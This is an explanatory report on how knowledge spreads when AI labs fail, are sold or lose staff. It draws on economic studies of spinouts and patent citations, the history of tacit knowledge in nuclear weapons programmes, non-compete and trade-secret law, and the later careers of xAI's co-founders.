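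Larger datasets have the same weakness. In *Born Different*, Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025) studied 63,561 American firms that first applied for a patent between 1981 and 1999. They classed 28 per cent as spinouts because at least one inventor on the firm's first patents had previously patented at another firm. About 36 per cent of the spinouts were still active after 15 years, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Spinouts also produced better patents if the parent had a larger technological lead, even among parents with the same number of recent patents. They list learning as a possible reason, along with selection, easier access to finance and greater motivation. Their definition of a spinout is also broad enough to include a start-up that merely hired an experienced inventor in time for its first patent.

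They also found that parents became less innovative for a time after inventors left to found companies, compared with firms whose inventors had moved to established employers. A firm can still use the knowledge that a departing inventor takes, but it loses the inventor's skill. That loss hurts the firm wherever the skill came from, so the finding fits both explanations.

Better evidence for learning comes from changes within a single company. Babina and Howell, in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, compared departures from the same American public companies in years of higher and lower research spending, so a company's lasting appeal to talented people cannot explain their results. Doubling research spending predicted an 8.4 per cent increase in the share of employees who left to join a start-up's founding team. For a company with 1,000 employees:

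Normally 13 employees (1.3 per cent) join a founding team within three years. Doubling research spending adds 1.1, bringing the total to about 14.

Babina and Howell found that research spending had a clear effect on how many employees left to found companies among those who had been there for at least three years before it, but no effect among those who had joined within a year of it. The extra founders were therefore not simply ambitious people hired for new projects. The estimated effect was about five times larger when the study used changes in research tax credits, which alter a company's spending for reasons unrelated to its staff's ideas. Research therefore seems to give existing employees something they can take to a new company, though the study doesn't measure how much better it makes them as founders.

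Selection is also a weaker objection to claims about the spread of capability than to claims about the success of companies. An exceptional person might found a successful company after working anywhere, but they wouldn't know a lab's unpublished training methods before joining it.

Babina and Howell found no measurable effect of research spending on moves to established firms, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out, as in Babina's work on distress. The margin of error runs from about 17 fewer moves per 1,000 employees to 7 more. An increase of 7 would be several times the increase in founders.

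The extra start-ups were also less likely than others to be in the parent's broad industry, by 4.2 per cent for each doubling of research spending. Babina and Howell think that companies let employees leave with ideas far from the main business. In their example, two Google employees left in 2006 to found WeatherBill, which used insights from Google's work on AI to price insurance for farmers. But Google went to court when a key employee in self-driving cars, a field it wanted for itself, left for Uber.

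Babina found the reverse after financial distress, when most of the extra founders stayed in their old employer's sector. The two studies define industries differently, but the contrast has a simple explanation. A healthy company develops its central ideas itself and gives up the marginal ones, while a company without money may be unable to develop even those central ideas. A thriving AI lab might therefore lose people mainly to companies that apply AI in other fields, while a failing one might lose the people who know how to train its best models.

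### Pushed and pulled spinouts

Founders who leave a closing company may take less with them, or be less suited to running a business, than founders who leave a healthy one. Researchers usually cannot tell why a founder left, so they look at what happened to the parent company. They call a spinout "pushed" if the parent closed at about the same time and "pulled" if it stayed open.

*Firm Spin-offs in Denmark 1981-2000* (Eriksson and Kuhn, 2004) used records of the entire Danish private sector to identify new firms founded by groups of people from the same workplace. According to Klepper and Thompson, the Danish data show that pulled spinouts in the parent's own industry survived longer than other new firms. *Characteristics and performance of new firms and spinoffs in Sweden* (Andersson and Klepper, 2013) also found that spinouts did better than other new firms, particularly if the parent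 continued to operate. Spinouts from larger parents added employees faster.

It is less clear whether pushed spinouts have any advantage over ordinary start-ups. Fackler and Schnabel (2016), in *Survival of spinoffs and other startups*, used data on half of all private-sector workplaces in Germany from 1976 to 2008. After allowing for differences such as size and the skill of the first employees, they found that pulled spinouts were generally the least likely to close, followed by pushed spinouts and then other start-ups. The gap between pushed and pulled spinouts was widest in the first three years. Dahl and Reichstein (2007) traced the earlier jobs of everyone who worked in a Danish start-up between 1980 and 2000, and also found that spinouts from surviving parents did better. But Danish spinouts from parents that had closed were less likely to survive than ordinary start-ups.

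Fackler and Schnabel also found, unexpectedly, that spinouts in the parent's own industry were no more likely to survive than spinouts in other industries. If founders mainly inherited technical know-how, it should have helped most in the industry it came from. General experience of running a business may matter more for survival across a whole economy, where most firms are not at a technological frontier.

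These findings seem to conflict with Babina's, since the start-ups she studied grew faster if their founders had left distressed firms. But most of those firms stayed open, whereas after a closure some people start a business because they cannot find a job. In the disk-drive industry, former employees of Lapine founded Comport and Kalok when it failed, and two more spinouts came out of Computer Memories as it declined after losing IBM, its largest customer. Franco and Filson found that spinouts from shrinking firms in that industry generally did not last as long as spinouts from growing ones.

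The penalty for pushed spinouts may be smaller in AI. A skilled researcher whose lab has closed can usually find another job, so those who found companies instead are more likely to have an idea they believe in. But the Swedish bankruptcy records suggest that some of the most able people will have left before the closure, and any companies they found may count as pulled. Comparing spinouts founded before and after the parent closed would then understate how many good companies the lab's failure produced.

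A spinout's survival is an imperfect measure of what its founders took with them. The founders of a spinout that closes after two years may already have taught their methods to a dozen new employees, who then take those methods to their next employers.

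## Does a company's knowledge outlive the company?

After a company closes, competitors can still read its patents and papers and take its products apart, and its former staff are looking for work. But in the disk-drive industry, other firms made less use of a firm's patents after it was gone than before.

### Citations before and after a firm's exit

Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, but It Isn't Fatal*, measured this with patent citations. Applicants for an American patent must list the earlier inventions they know to be relevant, and the patent examiner can add others. The number of later patents that cite an invention is therefore a rough guide to how much other people built on it, since an inventor may never have seen a patent that the examiner added.

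The study covers 5,179 disk-drive patents that 57 firms applied for between 1976 and 1997. Forty of the firms left the industry in that period. For each patent, Hoetker and Agarwal counted the citations from other firms in every year up to 1999.

Before these 40 firms exited, their patents drew about as many citations as survivors' patents of the same age, so the firms evidently did not fail because their inventions were useless to others. After the exit, their patents between one and eleven years old drew 18 to 40 per cent fewer citations than survivors' patents of the same age. The gap faded for older patents.

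That comparison makes no allowance for other differences between the firms or their patents. The study's full statistical model does, and it puts the average loss at 0.05 citations per patent per year, or 9 per cent. For 100 average patents:

They receive about 55 citations a year from other firms while their owner is in the industry (100 × 0.55), and about 50 after it leaves (100 × 0.50).

Exit lowers the yearly number by about 9 per cent on average, and this loss does not compound from year to year. Its size is uncertain, since a simpler version of the model gives about 6 per cent, which only just passes a one-sided test of statistical significance.

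By any of these figures, most of the use continued. Prairietek made disk drives for only five years, but patents cited one of its inventions 106 times in the eight years after the company left the industry. Optical Information Systems, a maker of flat-panel displays, shut down in 1999 after spending millions of dollars. Its former director of advanced technologies later told a trade magazine that many of its patents covered processes that had become standard. If AI follows the same pattern, a dissolved lab's papers and published models will keep most of their influence.

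### The loss of a working example

Hoetker and Agarwal think the patents became less useful because other firms could no longer watch the company behind them. Competitors can see which lines of research an operating firm continues or drops, how it gets past obstacles, and which of its inventions reach the market. They can also talk to its engineers. A patent describes only part of what others need to know to build on an invention, so they also learn from the firm's example.

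Suppose an AI lab publishes a new training method, uses it in its next model and drops it from the one after that. Competitors can guess that the method stopped helping in larger models. If the lab closes soon after publishing, they have to use their own computing power to find out whether the method still helps in larger models.

If the explanation is right, exit should do the most harm to inventions that depend heavily on a firm's unwritten habits. Hoetker and Agarwal tested four characteristics that they expected to go with such dependence, and three gave the predicted result. Exit reduced a patent's citations more if the firm had been in the industry longer when it applied, if the patent built on the firm's own earlier work, or if more inventors had contributed. While a firm was active, whether a patent cited the firm's own earlier patents made no clear difference to how often it was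 cited. After exit, a patent that cited only the firm's own earlier patents would draw an estimated 23 per cent or so fewer citations than one that cited none of them. The fourth characteristic, the range of technologies that a patent combined, had no clear effect, possibly because few disk-drive patents combined many.

The result for inventors bears most directly on what departing staff can carry with them. Each extra inventor on a patent raised its expected citations by 3.4 per cent while the firm was alive and lowered them by 1.6 per cent after it had gone. Compare a patent by six people with a similar one by two:

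The larger team's patent receives about 14 per cent more citations before the firm exits (1.034⁴ ≈ 1.14) and about 6 per cent fewer afterwards (0.984⁴ ≈ 0.94).

These patents lost the most, even though a larger team puts more people who understand the invention on the job market. If those people had carried everything with them, these patents should have held up best. Hoetker and Agarwal conclude that much of the knowledge lay in how the team worked together, which no single member could take to a new job. The change from a positive to a negative effect is statistically significant, but they do not report whether the 1.6 per cent fall is distinguishable from zero, so the safer reading is that a large team's advantage disappears once the firm is gone.

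The fall in citations is more striking because the study excludes a firm's citations to its own patents. An engineer who builds on an old invention while still at the firm adds nothing to the count, but if the firm closes and the engineer joins a competitor, the same citation is counted. Staff moving to competitors should therefore have raised the count even if nobody else learned anything.

But the study tracked patents, not people. Although citations fell on average, the few firms that hired a failed company's engineers may have used its inventions much more than before. That could matter a great deal in AI, where only a few companies can afford to train frontier models.

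Dissolved AI labs differ from the average disk-drive firm in two ways, one suggesting a smaller loss and the other a larger one. The 9 per cent loss is for a patent whose owner had been in the industry for 14 years when it applied. Each year less reduces the loss by about 5 percentage points, so the estimates, taken literally, imply no loss for firms with less than about 12 years' experience, and few AI labs are that old. That literal reading is doubtful because the statistical model assumes that every year of age matters equally, and because the patents of departed firms drew fewer citations in the simple comparison even though they tended to come from younger firms. AI models are also usually the work of large teams that build on their own earlier models, which was associated with a larger loss in disk drives.

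### Bad signs, lawsuits and secrets

Competitors may have had other reasons to cite defunct firms less. They may have taken a firm's exit as a sign that its technology was not worth pursuing, or left out citations because a defunct firm could not sue them for infringement.

Hoetker and Agarwal reply that both reasons should affect all of a firm's patents about equally, but the loss varied from patent to patent, mostly in the ways they had predicted. Fear of lawsuits also doesn't explain well why citations fell for large companies that closed only their disk-drive business. These companies could still sue, yet their patents lost at least as many citations as the rest. Hoetker and Agarwal accept that the other explanations may account for part of the average loss.

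If competitors mainly react to bad signs, they will neglect the methods of a dissolved AI lab whose models disappointed, but they may study those of one that built an excellent model and then ran out of money. If competitors mainly lack a working example, both labs' methods will be harder to use.

The study excluded acquired firms, so it is most relevant to a lab that becomes insolvent or one that gives up frontier models but survives as a business, as the large companies that stopped making disk drives did. It is much less relevant to a sale, an absorption or a licence-and-hire deal, in which most of the team may move together. Hoetker and Agarwal suggest that even such a team may lose something because it would work under new managers and with different incentives. They did not test this, and they leave open whether knowledge spreads further when a team scatters or stays together.

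A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that patents are public. The study measures how much other firms use public information, so it cannot show what happens to a company's secrets. A lab that publishes little is a poor working example for outsiders while it is operating, and when it closes, researchers who know its unpublished methods may move to several competitors at once. Its failure could then spread its secrets further even as outsiders use its published work less.

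Published model weights are another difference. A patent only describes an invention, whereas people who keep using a dissolved lab's open model would still have part of the working example. They would, however, lose the chance to see what the lab would have done next.

### What failed banks left behind

Research on banking seems at first to suggest the opposite. Knott and Posen (2005), in *Is failure good?*, found that failed American banks substantially reduced costs across their industry. On average, this benefit was larger than the failed entrants' own costs, and they conclude that failure appears to be good for the economy.

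The University of Michigan's *Business failures good for the economy* gives two reasons for the result. When many firms enter an industry, profit margins shrink and established companies have to cut costs. Surviving firms can also absorb knowledge that failed firms produced, for example by hiring people the failed firms trained or buying technology that suppliers improved for the failed firms.

This does not contradict the disk-drive study, because Knott and Posen in effect compare an industry that firms entered before failing with one they never entered, while Hoetker and Agarwal compare firms that died with firms that survived. A company can leave behind more knowledge than if it had never existed, but less than if it had survived. Posen told the University of Michigan that such spillovers occur "even in the absence of failure", so the benefits in banking came at least partly from the new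 firms' activity while they were open. The result does not show that closing them released more knowledge than keeping them open would have.

By the same reasoning, an ambitious AI lab would start to spread capability when it hires and trains its first researchers, whether or not it later fails. Its founders would have to count that spread as a harm or benefit of starting the lab, and only the additional spread as a consequence of its failure.

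The banking figures are a poor guide to the size of either effect. Some of the savings came from price competition, which can lower costs without anyone learning a competitor's methods. The figures also leave out any risk to the public, as does Franco and Filson's model of the disk-drive industry.

### Rebuilding the atomic bomb

Hoetker and Agarwal suspect that a firm's exit does more damage to unwritten knowledge than to patents, and that some of that knowledge is lost altogether. They cite the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, who argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, anyone who later wanted nuclear weapons would partly have to reinvent them.

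A chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews he and Spinardi conducted with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing experts. The designers told them that a newcomer with the right training in physics needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to write a secret textbook of everything a designer knows, but gave up. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that by 1995 the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling fast.

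The history of the atomic bomb also shows what a new team can do with different parts of an earlier team's knowledge. The Soviet Union had documents from the American project but none of its people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their first bombs, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to design it, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

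Britain had people but few documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the bomb without repeating the American work. Copying it still took five years. The scientists could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not worked on every part, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. The blocks of explosive around the core shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

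These times are an imprecise measure of how much knowledge was missing, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium and other British government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore do not put a number on the delay. Both efforts eventually succeeded.

A group that leaves a failed AI lab might be in a similar position to the British scientists. Twenty of the lab's two hundred researchers would know what the finished model looked like and how its main parts worked, but they could lack many of the intermediate steps in building it, especially if most of them came from the same department. A competitor that bought the lab's code but hired none of its staff would have the Soviet team's problem. Either could probably rebuild much of the lab's work, though the delay would depend on which steps were missing.

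Iraq tried to make up for missing skills by buying equipment. It acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from abroad, but by 1991 it still had no practical design for a nuclear weapon. A shortage of skilled people was an important reason, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium. A company that has plenty of chips and has read all the published papers might likewise gain more from a few engineers from a failed lab than from the lab's files.

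A team that keeps its tools but loses experienced people may not notice what it has lost. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, and some senior designers left near the end of that pause. The remaining staff came to trust their computer models more. A test after the pause showed that the models had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Someone who takes over a dissolved lab's training code could make a similar mistake by relying on parts that the original engineers knew to distrust. They would usually find out sooner, since testing an AI model is far easier than testing a bomb.

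MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to overstate the loss of knowledge. Later teams know that the task is possible, they can learn some of the skills in related fields such as civilian nuclear power, and they may find a simpler way to build something crude. All three apply at least as strongly to AI. When one lab closes, its competitors keep training large models and teaching new employees to do it.

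The nuclear argument concerns a whole field that stops work, perhaps for two generations. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with its materials and institutions. Closing a single AI lab does none of this to the AI field. Methods that only that lab had worked out could be lost if its team scatters before anyone else has learned them, but AI methods go out of date quickly, and competitors may already have found better ones.

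## Can contracts and the law stop departing staff from using what they know?

When a lab closes, its best unpublished methods may remain only in the memories of its former employees. Their freedom to use those methods in a new job depends on what they signed, where they work, and whether anyone still has a reason to sue them.

### What a former employer can forbid

A non-compete keeps a former employee out of competing companies for some time, whatever that person knows. A confidentiality duty lets them take the job but forbids them to disclose or use their old employer's confidential information. This duty usually comes from a clause in the employment contract and often has no end date. Trade-secret law applies even if the employee signed nothing. In the United States and Britain, it protects information that is valuable because few people know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to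 keep it secret. The owner can sue a person who takes or misuses the secret, and a new employer that knew or should have known where it came from.

Neither confidentiality duties nor trade-secret law covers the general skill that people acquire by doing a job. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, an English case from 1986, a poultry company lost its suit against its former sales manager, who had started a rival business using what he knew about its customers and prices. The Court of Appeal held that people who leave a job must keep trade secrets confidential but may use other confidential information that has become part of their own skill and knowledge.

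Departing staff are therefore free to use most of their tacit knowledge elsewhere. The exact mix of data behind a model could be a trade secret even if a researcher has only memorised it, but the ability to look at a noisy loss curve and guess what is wrong is a skill the researcher can take to a new job. American courts may also treat knowledge of failed experiments as a trade secret. But a researcher who knows that a method fails in large models can save a new employer months by never suggesting it, which leaves almost no evidence.

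According to *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008), companies use non-competes partly because an employer can rarely detect or prove a breach of confidentiality but can easily find out where somebody works. Even without a non-compete, some American courts will bar a person from a job that would inevitably lead them to disclose secrets, but California's courts won't. In practice, only a non-compete reliably keeps tacit knowledge away from a competitor, and only until it expires. AI methods go out of date quickly, so a one-year non-compete may be long enough.

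### Where non-competes are valid

California, where most leading American labs are based, makes almost all non-competes void. Its courts have long refused to let employers avoid this rule by choosing another state's law in the contract, and since 2024 a statute has made non-competes void there regardless of where the employee signed them. The main exception is that people who sell their ownership of a business can give the buyer a binding promise not to compete with it. This covers a founder who sells a lab outright, but not most of the lab's researchers. A licence-and-hire deal generally falls outside the exception because the founders keep their shares.

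The United States has no general federal ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, issued a rule in 2024 that would have banned non-competes for most workers. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. That left regulation to the states, whose laws differ widely. Florida passed a law in 2025 that allows non-competes of up to four years for some highly paid employees.

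British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. In November 2025 the British government published options for reforming non-competes, including a limit on their length and a complete ban. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, had non-competes of up to a year with some of its British staff and paid them during that time. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively. A lab that is running out of money cannot afford to pay researchers to stay idle.

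### How much non-competes reduce departures

Michigan banned non-competes in 1905 and repealed the ban in March 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a reform of competition law. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes, and two labour lawyers told Marx and colleagues that the change had come as a surprise. The repeal works much like an experiment because it was not a response to how often people were changing jobs.

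Marx and colleagues used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had patented before the repeal, either in Michigan or in another state that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer in the same state. After the repeal, Michigan's inventors moved 19.8 per cent less often than they would have if they had followed the trend in the other states. This estimate excludes the car industry. Inventors at Michigan's carmakers became more mobile in the same period, so the industry's troubles do not explain the fall.

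The effect was stronger for specialists. An increase of one standard deviation in specialisation reduced moves by a further 12.4 per cent. Marx and colleagues contrast a programmer, who can find work in many industries, with a speech-recognition scientist, whose likely employers nearly all compete with the current one. Researchers whose main skill is training frontier models are also limited mostly to their employer's competitors.

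Because the study counts only moves within a state, it overstates how well non-competes keep know-how in one place. The repeal also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes, especially inventors whose work had the most impact. A non-compete in Boston might likewise encourage a good AI researcher to move to San Francisco.

Non-competes also affect which spinouts people found. Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2014), in *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete*, compared spinouts across 30 states. States differ in more than their non-compete law, so the study used law firms as a baseline, because no state's courts enforce non-competes against departing lawyers. With invented numbers:

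Strict states have 4 spinouts per 1,000 firms and lenient states have 7, a gap of 3. If the gap among law firms is 1, non-competes account for the other 2.

Strict states had fewer spinouts in the parent firm's own industry, but those spinouts were larger and more likely to survive their early years. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters mainly weaker founders, which is the screening referred to in the title of the published version, *Screening Spinouts?* (2018). A summary by Maryland Smith Research (2017), which puts the sample at 5.5 million new firms, adds that spinouts in strict states tended to come from smaller parents, perhaps because large companies are more willing to sue. If AI follows the same pattern, the spinouts that non-competes prevent are mostly not the ones that would have spread the most capability.

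Baslandze and Vardishvili found a similar fall in spinouts founded by inventors. When they compared each firm with its own record at other times, one extra point on an index of strictness went with about 3.5 per cent fewer spinouts. California scores 0 on this index and Florida has scored as high as 9. If every point matters equally:

A firm would have about 28 per cent fewer spinouts under Florida's rules than under California's (e^(−0.036 × 9) ≈ 0.72).

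Non-competes also matter when a company is in trouble. Babina found that more employees left for startups when their firms were in distress, but mainly in states less willing to enforce non-competes. However, most of the distressed firms in her data stayed in business and could still threaten to sue.

### Suing a competitor over its new employees

Labs in California have to rely on trade-secret law. In June 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets by hiring its staff. Law360 reported in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* that xAI had already revised its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. Lin did not let xAI revise it again. xAI also had not shown that OpenAI induced one of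 the engineers, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). A company can evidently hire a competitor's engineers without becoming liable for anything they may have taken.

Apple has made more progress with its own suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026 over consumer devices. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple had not shown that it owned "a protectable trade secret", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to order former Apple employees at OpenAI to stop using Apple's proprietary information, Claims Journal reported in *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less willing to let Apple inspect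 every device that might hold its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026).

OpenAI denies the allegations and has itself alleged that an employee who came from Apple and later went back sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. Apple said it had found nothing to support this.

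Apple's former employees at OpenAI can keep their jobs and use their general skills even if Apple wins the order it is seeking. Apple's lawyer told the court that only "a few bad apples" among them were at fault. Taking files, supplier details or engineering data also leaves evidence that a court can examine. A researcher who remembers how a lab stabilised a training run may leave none, so Apple's progress is a poor guide to whether a lab could protect its training methods in the same way.

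### Who enforces the duties after a lab fails

Apple and xAI can pay for years of litigation. An insolvent lab has an administrator or bankruptcy trustee, whose job is to raise money for its creditors. The administrator or trustee can sue over stolen secrets, but this makes sense only if the likely damages are well above the cost. Selling the secrets is usually easier, and the buyer can then sue anyone who misuses them. If nobody buys the secrets and nobody keeps the lab's documents and code secure, the secrets may lose their legal protection, because the law requires reasonable steps to keep them secret.

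Insolvency can also end non-competes. Under an English rule from 1909, an employer that wrongfully dismisses an employee can no longer enforce that person's non-compete. A lab that runs out of money and dismisses its researchers without notice or pay would probably free them to join any competitor. Massachusetts does not allow employers to enforce non-competes against people they have laid off. These rules protect people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, but they also make non-competes weakest when a whole team is leaving at once.

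Prosecutors can bring charges even if the lab no longer exists. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Ding had copied files, and prosecutors would find it much harder to convict someone who took only what they remembered.

If a lab is sold as a whole, the buyer gets its secrets and usually its rights against former staff. In a licence-and-hire deal, the startup keeps those rights but can agree not to use them, as Inflection did in return for payment from Microsoft. Confidentiality duties exist for the employer's benefit, so the employer can waive them for money. A lab's founders may have required secrecy because they thought its methods were dangerous, but the duty does not stop a later owner, or an administrator, from selling those methods to the highest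 bidder.

### Merger review of licence-and-hire deals

In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the licence, counted as a merger it could review. It cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation, because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to reduce competition substantially.

Other authorities had more trouble with jurisdiction. Germany's competition authority concluded in November 2024 that the deal was a merger but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority to review it. The European Commission had to stop pursuing the deal after the European Union's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer mergers to the Commission unless they had the power to review those mergers themselves. In the United States, companies must report large acquisitions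 in advance, but they usually do not have to report hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid review.

Closer review might not reduce the spread of capability. A competition authority considers whether a deal will leave customers with fewer or worse choices, and by that standard it is good if several companies gain a failed lab's know-how. An authority could prohibit a deal or cancel a licence, but it cannot make researchers stay at a company they want to leave. If it stopped one large company from hiring a whole team, the members might join several different rivals, and more organisations would learn the lab's methods.

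### The case against restraints

Non-competes harm employees who have done nothing wrong. *Locked in*, a University of Michigan comparison of American states, found that high-tech workers earned less and changed jobs less often where courts enforced non-competes strongly. *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2024) randomly varied the terms of about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Removing a non-compete increased moves between two competing employers by 30 to 57 per cent and raised workers' total earnings from them by 12 to 16 per cent. The experiment found no sign that more information leaked to competitors, but a recruiter on a short contract has few secrets to leak, so that result is weak evidence about AI researchers.

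Non-competes also harm people who never signed one. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement led companies to spend more on research but reduced patenting overall. Inventors moved less and founded fewer companies, and knowledge spread more slowly. Baslandze and Vardishvili use an economic model to estimate that ending non-competes in the United States would raise annual growth by 0.10 percentage points. Their estimate accounts for the harm to parent firms, whose rate of innovation fell by about 8 per cent in the year after an inventor left to found a company.

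People who worry about the spread of frontier AI could accept all of these findings and still want non-competes, because they want to slow that spread. But non-competes also apply to a lab's safety researchers, so they slow the spread of safety know-how too.

Non-competes also make it harder to leave an employer over its conduct. Balan (2021), an FTC employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that they can trap workers with exploitative or abusive employers. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who thinks a lab is taking dangerous risks. If every other lab where the researcher could do similar work is a competitor, resigning may mean months outside the field, and managers who know this have less reason to listen to objections.

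Paying people during a non-compete, as DeepMind reportedly does, removes much of the financial cost of resigning, but they still can't work on safety elsewhere until it ends. Confidentiality duties leave people free to change jobs, and the law limits how far those duties can stop them from speaking out. American federal law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Since January 2026, California has also protected some employees of frontier AI developers who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities, even if the developer has broken no law.

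## Where did the staff of failed, sold and dissolved AI labs go?

Larger companies bought two of the best-known AI labs that have failed or faltered since 2023, xAI and China's Light Years Beyond. Three others, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, signed licence-and-hire deals, while Stability AI and Thinking Machines Lab kept going after losing senior people. None of these labs shut down and dismissed everyone, so where their staff went is good evidence of what happens after a sale or a deal, but poor evidence of what happens after an insolvency.

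### xAI's eleven co-founders

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Most of them came from Google or its lab DeepMind, and Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic had worked at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). The team therefore brought much know-how from other labs, and some of what its members later took with them did not originate at xAI.

Four of xAI's co-founders had left by the time SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Kosic went back to OpenAI in mid-2024 and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Szegedy joined Math Inc., a startup whose AI turns ordinary mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. Babuschkin resigned in August 2025 and Greg Yang in January 2026, according to headlines on *xAI*, a page about the company on the Chinese news site DoNews. Yang had Lyme disease and became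 an informal adviser.

The other seven left within two months of the sale. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within 48 hours of each other, Toby Pohlen followed at the end of February, and Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang had left by mid-March. According to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), the last two were Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), and Ross Nordeen, Musk's "right-hand operator".

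In November 2026, Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal, which builds AI that forecasts events, a much narrower aim than xAI's. Its first product, Time Portal, is a web archive that lets an AI agent pick any date in the past 30 years, search only the pages that existed then, and practise forecasting without seeing what happened next. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the company in which agents answered 347 prediction-market questions while they were still open, then again weeks later through Time Portal. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, so the archive seems to reproduce the past faithfully, though the test didn't measure whether the forecasts were accurate.

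Babuschkin's company, River AI, helps other companies adapt open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to their own needs. It raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, about four months after he incorporated it. River says that a customer without its own team to manage the computers can carry out a complex run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, in 15 to 20 minutes (Stanciuc, 2026, *River AI raised $1.1bn*). Nobody outside the company has tested this. If it is roughly true, River could spread capability more widely than another frontier lab would, because many organisations could use reinforcement learning, which few of them have the skill to do themselves. However, they would be relying on River's service and might learn little of the skill.

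When Babuschkin left xAI, he planned to start a venture capital firm that would support AI safety research and startups. A list of the co-founders' destinations made at the end of 2025 would have classed him as an investor.

Some less prominent xAI staff also founded companies. Yuchen He and Eric Zelikman co-founded Humans&, a lab that plans to train models for helping people work together (Faisal, *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*, 2026). Of xAI's spinouts, it is the closest to a new general lab, although its other founders came from Anthropic, Google and Stanford. Ying Sheng, who co-created SGLang, a widely used program for running large models efficiently, left to co-found RadixArk (量子位, *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机*, 2026). RadixArk builds software for running and training models and does not compete to make the best model.

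Faisal presents these companies as a wave that followed xAI's merger with SpaceX. That timing fits Epochal, but Babuschkin had resigned six months before the merger, and Humans& had already announced its first $480 million of funding in January. The merger explains at most some of xAI's spinouts.

Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok also left after the sale. Some resigned and others lost their jobs. Meta and Thinking Machines Lab hired some of them. This is the best available evidence on xAI's ordinary staff, but it doesn't show where most of them went.

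### Did xAI fail?

xAI technically counts as a failed lab because it no longer pursues frontier AI under its own control. Musk said in May 2026 that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and in July it took the name SpaceXAI (Moon 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). By then Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive, was running it (Wayt 2026, *SpaceX and xAI*), and its chief financial officer had left in April. Musk had said in March that xAI was "not built right first time around" (Bloomberg 2026, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*).

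But Musk also controls SpaceX, so the person in charge did not change. xAI was not short of money either. It had raised $20 billion in January, and the sale valued it at $250 billion. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that xAI kept hiring while its founders left. By May, SpaceX was reportedly planning to buy Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, so it had probably not given up on AI.

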